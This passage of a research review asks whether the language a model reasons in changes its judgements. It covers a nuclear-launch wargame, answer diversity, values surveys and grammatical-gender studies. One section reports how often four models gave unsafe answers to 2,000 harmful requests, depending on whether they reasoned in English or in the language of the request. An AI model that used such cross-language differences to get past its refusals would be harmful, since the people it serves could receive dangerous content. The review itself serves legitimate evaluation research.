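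Sonnet was the only model in the crossed test. In the main experiment, Anthropic's two other models and Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less often in Japanese in at least one version of the game. The remaining five models did not, but four of them launched in at least 83% of runs in every condition, which left little room for a difference. Touchent concludes that language can change a model's decision only when the model is not already strongly inclined toward one choice. Even then, Japanese doesn't always reduce launches. When Alpha was winning, Gemini Flash 3 launched in 79% of English runs and 85% of Japanese runs.

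Models also didn't always launch less often in languages other than English. With Alpha winning, Gemini Pro launched in 53% of runs in English, 13% in Japanese, and 100% in both French and Portuguese. Sonnet never launched in French. The effect therefore depends on the language and the model, whereas the foreign-language effect in people would suggest a general shift in any language other than English. These results don't show whether the effect in Japanese comes from the language itself or from what people have written in it.

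### Keeping the question and the answer in English

In both of these studies, the output language could change along with the reasoning language. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, prevented this. They asked questions in English and set the reasoning language by starting each trace with a translation of "Okay, the user is asking", rather than by instructing the model to be a native speaker. When the trace ended, they added an English phrase that led the model to answer in English.

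They measured how varied the answers were. They gave four models 100 questions with no single right answer, and collected 15 answers to each question for each of 15 reasoning languages. Another model then sorted the answers into groups that were equivalent in substance. The score is:

distinct score = number of groups / number of answers

When the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, reasoned in English, it gave about 4.3 different answers out of 15 (28.6%). When it reasoned in the other 14 languages, it averaged 5.4 (36.0%). The four models' average gains from reasoning outside English ranged from 5.3 to 7.7 percentage points. On a second set of 100 questions, the gains were smaller, at about two points or less for three of the models and 6.6 for the fourth.

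The gain also depended on the language. Xu and Zhang averaged the hidden states of the traces in each language and measured how far each average lay from the English one:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity

The four models gave more varied answers in languages farther from English, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.88. As in Martins and Dunn's test with language centres, this distance mostly reflects the language rather than the content.

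The results for individual languages don't fit the idea that reasoning in a language less like English leads a model to less English ideas. Reasoning in Norwegian, which is closely related to English and has similar grammar, raised Qwen3-8B's score by 11 points. Reasoning in Chinese, which is unrelated to English and has a different grammar, raised it by less than one. In a DeepSeek model, the gains were 14 points for Norwegian and 3 for Chinese.

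A likelier explanation is that the models have had less practice. These Chinese-made models have probably seen far more reasoning in Chinese than in Norwegian, and less practice may make their reasoning more erratic and their answers more varied. Xu and Zhang found only a small loss of quality when models reasoned in languages other than English, with average scores between 1.0 and 2.2 points lower out of 100. The extra answers are therefore unlikely to have been mostly nonsense, but a good answer can still come from erratic reasoning.

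Xu and Zhang also tested questions about values, which are closer to moral judgement. They put multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, to four models 15 times each. They measured the spread of the answers with entropy, scaled so that 0 means the same answer every time and 100 means an even spread:

entropy = −Σ p log p

Here *p* is the share of the answers that went to each option. Qwen3-8B scored 40 when it always reasoned in English, 59 when it reasoned once in each of the 15 languages, and 52 when the question was translated into those languages instead. In all four models, changing the reasoning language spread the answers more than translating the question did. Asking a model in English for novel answers also spread the answers well, and in the largest model it spread them more than changing the reasoning language did. A greater spread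 doesn't show whether reasoning in any one language consistently leads a model to favour particular values.

### How well do the results hold up?

Together, the three studies make it likely that getting a model to reason in another language can change its answers even when the question stays in English. They disagree about the size of the change. Li and colleagues found an average shift of several points across nine models, while Touchent found a very large one in a single model and scenario. Only Xu and Zhang kept the output language fixed, and they measured variety rather than which verdict a model reached. So nobody has yet shown that changing the language of the trace, without also changing the persona or output language, moves a model towards a particular moral judgement.

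The closest outside test gives a weak result. Tam and colleagues also sent their four models 2,000 requests likely to draw harmful answers. They translated the requests into seven languages and used opening words to make the models reason either in English or in the language of the request. The table shows the four models' average rate of unsafe answers.

| Language of the request | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in that language |
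|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 7.7% | 7.4% |
| Spanish | 12.3% | 13.3% |
| Russian | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| Japanese | 9.9% | 9.5% |
| Korean | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| Telugu | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Swahili | 3.5% | 3.6% |

The difference was more than about one point only for Russian, where the models were safer when they reasoned in English. Reasoning in Japanese made almost no difference, which counts against any general tendency for it to make models more cautious. This doesn't directly contradict Touchent, which used different models and involved winning a game rather than refusing a harmful request.

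*GYROval* (2026) found even less difference between languages. It gave 11 models scenarios designed to reveal their cultural values and checked whether the results changed when the test was in Russian. The results for ten models shifted slightly in the same direction, but only 2 of 22 comparisons were statistically significant, and neither remained so after a correction for the number of tests. An earlier study by the same team asked models directly about their attitudes and found large differences between languages. Some of the differences in other studies might therefore also shrink if the researchers asked about concrete situations.

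Many moral verdicts also seem to depend little on a reasoning trace. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five models with their reasoning switched on and off. The verdict changed in 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. If removing the trace changes so few verdicts, translating it is unlikely to change many more, at least for those scenarios. In Li and colleagues' study, by contrast, the instruction to reason in Chinese changed 10–13% of an older Claude model's verdicts. The dilemmas may have been harder, or the persona and the output language may have caused some of the changes.

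An experiment that varies the input, reasoning and output languages separately could settle whether the reasoning language changes a model's judgements. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a plan for one, though it has no results yet and concerns efficiency, not moral judgement. Once a model has written its reasoning trace, the researchers will copy its exact internal state and have the copies answer in eight languages. Any systematic difference between the copies must come from the output language. The researchers will also group the runs by the reasoning language they assigned, even when the model used another one, so that failures to follow the instruction, like Ernie's, don't distort the comparison.

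## Do the effects in models come from the language itself or from the texts written in it?

Claude Sonnet's restraint in the Japanese version of the nuclear game might come from the grammar or vocabulary of Japanese, or from the many Japanese texts in its training data that describe what an atomic bomb does to people. Only an effect of grammar or vocabulary would support the weak hypothesis. If the texts are responsible, a model trained on English translations of them should be just as restrained when it reasons in English.

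Language and culture are harder to separate in a model than in people, because a model trained only on text learns both from the same sentences.

### Rival causes and how to test them

Other things besides culture can change along with the language. The table lists six possible explanations for the effects other than grammar and vocabulary, with a test that would isolate each.

| Rival cause | Test |
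|---|---|
| Cultural content of the texts | Train one model on Japanese texts and another on English translations of them |
| Amount of training text | Give the same model more practice in the language and see whether the effect shrinks |
| Tokenisation | Use one language in two scripts, such as Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin letters |
| Length of the trace | Compare traces that contain the same number of reasoning steps |
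| Adopted persona | Tell the model it is Japanese but have it reason in English |
| Translation of the prompt | Translate the Japanese prompt back into English and run it again |

A result can be labeled "linguistic relativity" even when the content of the texts is the likelier cause. In *Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models is Shaped by Human Language*, Semakin, Losev and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models to rank different shapes of the same molecule by stability. Most of the models relied heavily on electrical attraction, including hydrogen bonds, which chemists write about a great deal, and neglected strain spread across the molecule. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.67 overall but −0.72 on 90 pairs in which the shape with more hydrogen bonds was less stable. Semakin and colleagues call this bias "a machine analogue of linguistic relativity",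 but its likelier source is what chemists write about, since training on the same textbooks in Russian would presumably produce the same bias.

Researchers can separate the effects of culture from those of language by comparing cultures that share a language. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) points out that a medical question in Spanish could come from a doctor in Madrid or a health worker in rural Mexico. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) uses Portuguese to check whether a model's answers are closer to the values of Portugal or of Brazil. If they were closer to Brazil's, a larger supply of Brazilian text could explain the difference, but Portuguese grammar hardly could.

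*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) varied both the language of the prompt and whether it named the user's country. Naming the country moved all three models' answers towards collectivist values, by 0.55 to 1.21 standard deviations. When the country stayed the same, switching from English to the local language moved Claude's answers further towards collectivist values but moved Gemini's towards individual autonomy. Grammar alone can't explain these opposite shifts, because both models were prompted in the same languages. The speakers' culture can't explain them either, unless the two models learned different things about it.

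### Words for what the bomb left behind

Touchent suggests that Japanese vocabulary might explain the model's restraint. The prefix *hibaku* marks people and things that an atomic bomb irradiated. It forms single words for a survivor, a piano, a streetcar, a building and a parasol tree, where English needs a phrase such as "atomic bomb survivor". Five of these compounds have Japanese Wikipedia articles with no English equivalent, including one about 12 surviving pianos. Touchent proposes that a model has to reason in Japanese to use these ideas as single units, which might explain why the reasoning language mattered more than the language of the prompt.

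This would be a Whorfian cause, like the surfers' short words for waves. However, of the 8,646 reasoning traces Touchent collected across all models and languages, none contained *hibakusha*, the word for a survivor of the bomb, and "Hiroshima" appeared only once. Touchent replies that the influence works through the general style of Japanese writing about such matters. For example, the word *dōgi*, "moral duty", appeared in 37% of Claude Opus's Japanese traces when its side was losing, while "moral" appeared in 3% of the English ones. But *dōgi* has no special connection with the bomb, so this is a different explanation from the one about *hibaku*.

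The French results are also a problem for the proposal. When its side was winning, Sonnet never launched in French either, and in its French traces it mostly called a launch excessive or gratuitous, so a model can evidently become restrained without any *hibaku* words.

Touchent also concedes that "Japanese grammar alone does not produce restraint", because several models launched almost every time in Japanese. This is true, but the same result is equally good evidence that the texts alone do not produce restraint, since those models were presumably also trained on Japanese texts about Hiroshima.

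Touchent tested only nuclear weapons, but an experimenter could rerun the game with an equally destructive invented weapon. If Sonnet remained more restrained in Japanese, Japanese writing about Hiroshima would be a less likely cause. If the difference disappeared, the nuclear subject matter would be the better explanation.

### Gender and tense in models

Obligatory features, such as the future tense, should provide a clearer test than vocabulary. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) asked GPT models to choose between rewards now and later in 22 languages. The models were more patient in the ten languages that don't require a future tense, as Keith Chen had found in people. But the models had learned from texts by the same populations, so they could have reproduced the human pattern whatever its cause.

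Grammatical gender looks more promising, since the gender of a word for an object is mostly arbitrary. If texts described keys differently depending on the gender of the word, a model could pick up the association. *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics* (2023) looked for this in Wikipedia articles in German, Hebrew, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. Nouns of different genders did appear with different adjectives. But a noun's meaning can influence both its gender and its adjectives. If a language happened to put most of its words for machines in the masculine, for instance, "heavy" would often go with masculine nouns. The study therefore estimated which adjectives would appear if nouns kept their meanings and all had the same gender *g*:

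p(adjective | gender set to *g*) = Σ p(meaning) p(adjective | *g*, meaning)

Changing *g* in this formula made almost no difference. Training on texts in these languages apparently does little to make a model associate keys with masculinity or femininity.

Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Content*, found that grammatical gender had a large effect in programs that generate images. They chose 200 nouns for people where the noun's gender goes against the stereotype, such as the French *une sentinelle* ("a guard"), which is feminine. Masculine nouns produced men in 73% of the images that showed a clear sex, compared with 22% for the English equivalents. Feminine nouns produced women in 38% of these images, compared with 28% in English.

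Saeed and colleagues conclude that the structure of a language shapes the images independently of content. But their French prompts included words that agree with the noun, such as *un seul … engagé* for the masculine and *une seule … engagée* for the feminine. In descriptions of people, such forms usually indicate the person's sex, so the French prompts contained information that the English ones lacked. The effect does come from an obligatory feature of French, but it resembles the effect in the German experiment on naming celebrities more than the one claimed for keys and bridges.

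A model may also fail to reproduce a difference between two languages. According to *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026), Chinese speakers switch more easily than English speakers between their own viewpoint and someone else's when they interpret words like "this" and "that". Gemini 2.5 Pro answered similarly in both languages, with rates differing by at most six percentage points in each of four conditions.

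### Causes before effects

The most direct test of sentence structure is BICAUSE, a set of 400 short causal chains in matched English and Chinese versions. *Under the Shadow of Babel* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents each chain in two orders. One forward version reads "Once toaster heats, bread toasts, then aroma spreads." The reversed version starts with the aroma and works back to the toaster. The model has to name the final result of the toaster heating up. Both orders are grammatical in Chinese, but Wang and colleagues say that Chinese writers rarely use the reversed one, whereas English writers often put the effect first.

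The study mainly used Qwen1.5-1.8B, a small model with 1.8 billion parameters, and measured its attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. In forward chains, the model gave the cause the most attention in Chinese but spread its attention more evenly in English. It also attended more to subjects and to "once" and "if" in Chinese, and more to verbs and to "then" and "therefore" in English. In reversed Chinese chains, it concentrated on whatever came first, as if the cause always came first.

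Its accuracy fell much more in Chinese than in English when the order changed. But the results for the other models, in the paper's appendix, are very different. The table leaves out two small Llama models, which did poorly even on forward chains.

| Model | English, forward | English, reversed | Chinese, forward | Chinese, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 91.0% | 88.5% | 91.2% | 76.8% |
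| Mistral-7B | 95.8% | 93.8% | 88.5% | 81.5% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 93.2% | 95.5% | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 96.8% | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 92.8% | 90.5% | 91.8% | 94.0% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 95.5% | 97.0% | 92.2% | 96.2% |

All four larger Qwen models did slightly better on the reversed Chinese chains than on the forward ones. If Chinese itself made reversed chains hard to follow, these models should have had trouble with them too.

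Lack of training examples explains this pattern better. A small model that has seen few reversed chains in Chinese may fall back on the usual order, while a larger one learns to handle rare sentences. Wang and colleagues also attribute the drop to how rare the reversed order is in the training text. The usual order is optional, so it doesn't meet Whorf's condition that the feature be obligatory, though one could still call this a Whorfian habit because the order is part of how people use Chinese. A researcher could test the rarity explanation by training the small model on Chinese text in which reversed chains are as common as in English, which should make the drop disappear.

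Wang and colleagues also compared the hidden states at the end of each chain. The English and Chinese versions were the most similar pair in most layers, and all four versions became fairly similar by the last layers. They interpret this as a shared understanding that forms when reasoning succeeds. But they included only chains that led to correct answers in both versions, so they can't tell whether the hidden states also converge when the model answers incorrectly.

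### 196 concepts in 81 languages

Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, used models to compare languages on a much larger scale. They took words for 196 basic concepts in 81 languages and fed them one at a time into two older models, mBERT and XLM-R. These are encoders, which turn text into lists of numbers but are not designed to write answers. For each language, the researchers calculated how far apart every pair of concepts was, for example whether "hand" was closer to "foot" than to "river". They then compared the rankings of all 19,110 pairs between languages:

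dissimilarity = 1 − rank correlation

A dissimilarity of 0 means the two rankings are the same, and 1 means they are unrelated. The average was 0.91 in mBERT and 0.93 in XLM-R. Concepts in the "Socio-Cultural" group, which included colours and numbers, differed less between languages than those in the "Nature & Motion" group (0.87 and 0.92 in mBERT). Words for family members were in a third group, "Biological Core".

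These averages are much more likely to be poor measurements than evidence that speakers of two typical languages organise basic concepts in almost unrelated ways. Both encoders learned from running text, where neighbouring words help determine a word's meaning, but here each word appeared alone. The researchers had to exclude Javanese because more than half of its usable vectors were identical.

The concepts differed more between less closely related languages, but spelling could also produce part of this pattern, even if speakers of all the languages thought alike. The measure of relatedness was how similar the languages' basic words are in form. Dutch and Afrikaans spell many words alike, so an encoder may split them into the same tokens and give them similar numbers.

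The study included no human participants, and Wang, Qin and Liu say researchers still need to compare the results with speakers' judgements. Even accurate word vectors might not match those judgements, since people who name containers differently can still make similar judgements about how alike the containers are.

### One network, two sets of colour words

Changing only the words avoids most of these confounds. *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* did this in a simulation of 12 brain areas. The network first learned to respond to two blues and two greens, and separately learned some word forms that had no meaning yet. Then an "English" copy of the network learned one word for both blues, and a "Russian" copy learned a different word for each. Both copies learned a single word for the greens, so the greens served as a control.

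The table shows how different the responses to the two shades were in the network's visual areas. Higher numbers mean a greater difference.

| Stage | Two blues | Two greens |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning what the words mean | 7.27 | 7.18 |
| After learning the English words | 7.02 | 6.76 |
| After learning the Russian words | 7.62 | 6.75 |

Two shades became more alike when they shared a word and less alike when they had separate words. The copies had the same experience of colour, and no culture came with the words, so the labels must have caused the difference. The changes to the blues were small, at about 3% and 5%. The gap was much larger across all the areas analysed (7.92 in the English copy and 11.93 in the Russian one), but these include areas for hearing and pronouncing words, where two words would produce more varied activity than one even if the colours looked the same.

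The simulation shows that labels can change a visual representation, but not that they do so in people. The researchers represented each shade as an arbitrary set of cells and chose how much the sets overlapped. They also used a learning rule that strengthens connections between cells that are active together, so a shared word can easily make the representations of two shades more similar. The simulation's match with the brain responses of Greek speakers gives it some support, but those responses are now in doubt.

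### Training models on matched texts

Language models allow a similar experiment with whole languages. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models of the same design, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight languages, to test whether the second language changed how a model represents English concepts. For example, a model that also learned Chinese might place "wedding dress" closer to "red" and further from "white".

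After aligning each pair of models on 3,000 common English words, the researchers placed 1,000 other English concepts along 50 such contrasts. Two models can differ by chance, so they subtracted the difference between English-only models with different random starting points:

effect of the second language = difference between bilingual and English-only models − difference between English-only models

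The result was positive in all 32 comparisons. It remained positive when both models were trained on equal amounts of English, and when they shared no English documents. On average, the effect was largest in the middle layers. This experiment comes closest so far to testing the lasting version of the hypothesis, since a second language changed how models represented concepts in English.

The study by Mukherjee and colleagues still doesn't separate the effect of the language from that of the texts. The Chinese documents were not translations of the English ones, so they may have brought their own subjects and attitudes. A useful control would be a model trained on English translations of the same Chinese documents. Mukherjee and colleagues also trained each bilingual combination from only one random starting point, so the shift of a single concept in one of these models could be due to chance.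 They did not test whether the changes affected what the models wrote.

Other researchers have trained models on altered versions of a single language, and *Mission* (2024) reviews this work. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) used versions of nine languages that no community could plausibly speak, including an Italian in which sentences run backwards from the fourth token. *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (2025) rewrote English and Japanese with other word orders. Its models seemed to learn the altered text more slowly, but eventually predicted it about as well as the real text. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) came closest to keeping content equal, by changing the word order of the same European Parliament speeches in ten languages. But these experiments measured how easily models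 learn a language, not whether the language affects their conclusions.

A decisive experiment would combine this method with a test of judgement. It needs two bodies of text that have the same content but differ in one obligatory feature. Arbitrary gender would suit this because it adds almost no information. Splitting "blue" into two words would not work well, because someone would have to decide which shade each sentence meant, and that would add information. A researcher could take ordinary English, put words for women in one class and words for men in another, and assign every noun for an object to one of the two at random, with matching articles and adjectives. A second version would swap the classes of all the objects, so if "key" was in the women's class, it would move to the men's.

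Each model would also learn from some unaltered English, so that it could take the test without any gender marking, just as Italian-English bilinguals named animals in English. The test would measure how strongly the model associates each object with women:

effect of gender = average score in the women's class − average score in the men's class

The same nouns would appear in both averages, so their meanings would cancel out. If the effect were larger than the variation between models trained on the same version, grammar would be the only plausible cause. To look for a temporary effect, the researcher could ask one model the same question twice, having it reason once with gender marking and once without.

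Unlike Pepinsky's imagined experiment on babies, this one would be ethical, and it would take fairly little compute, since the models in *Double Trouble* have only 310 million parameters. A positive result would show that an obligatory feature can influence a model's judgement by itself. Explaining why Sonnet launched less often in Japanese would require a separate experiment that trains models on the same Japanese texts in the original and in translation.
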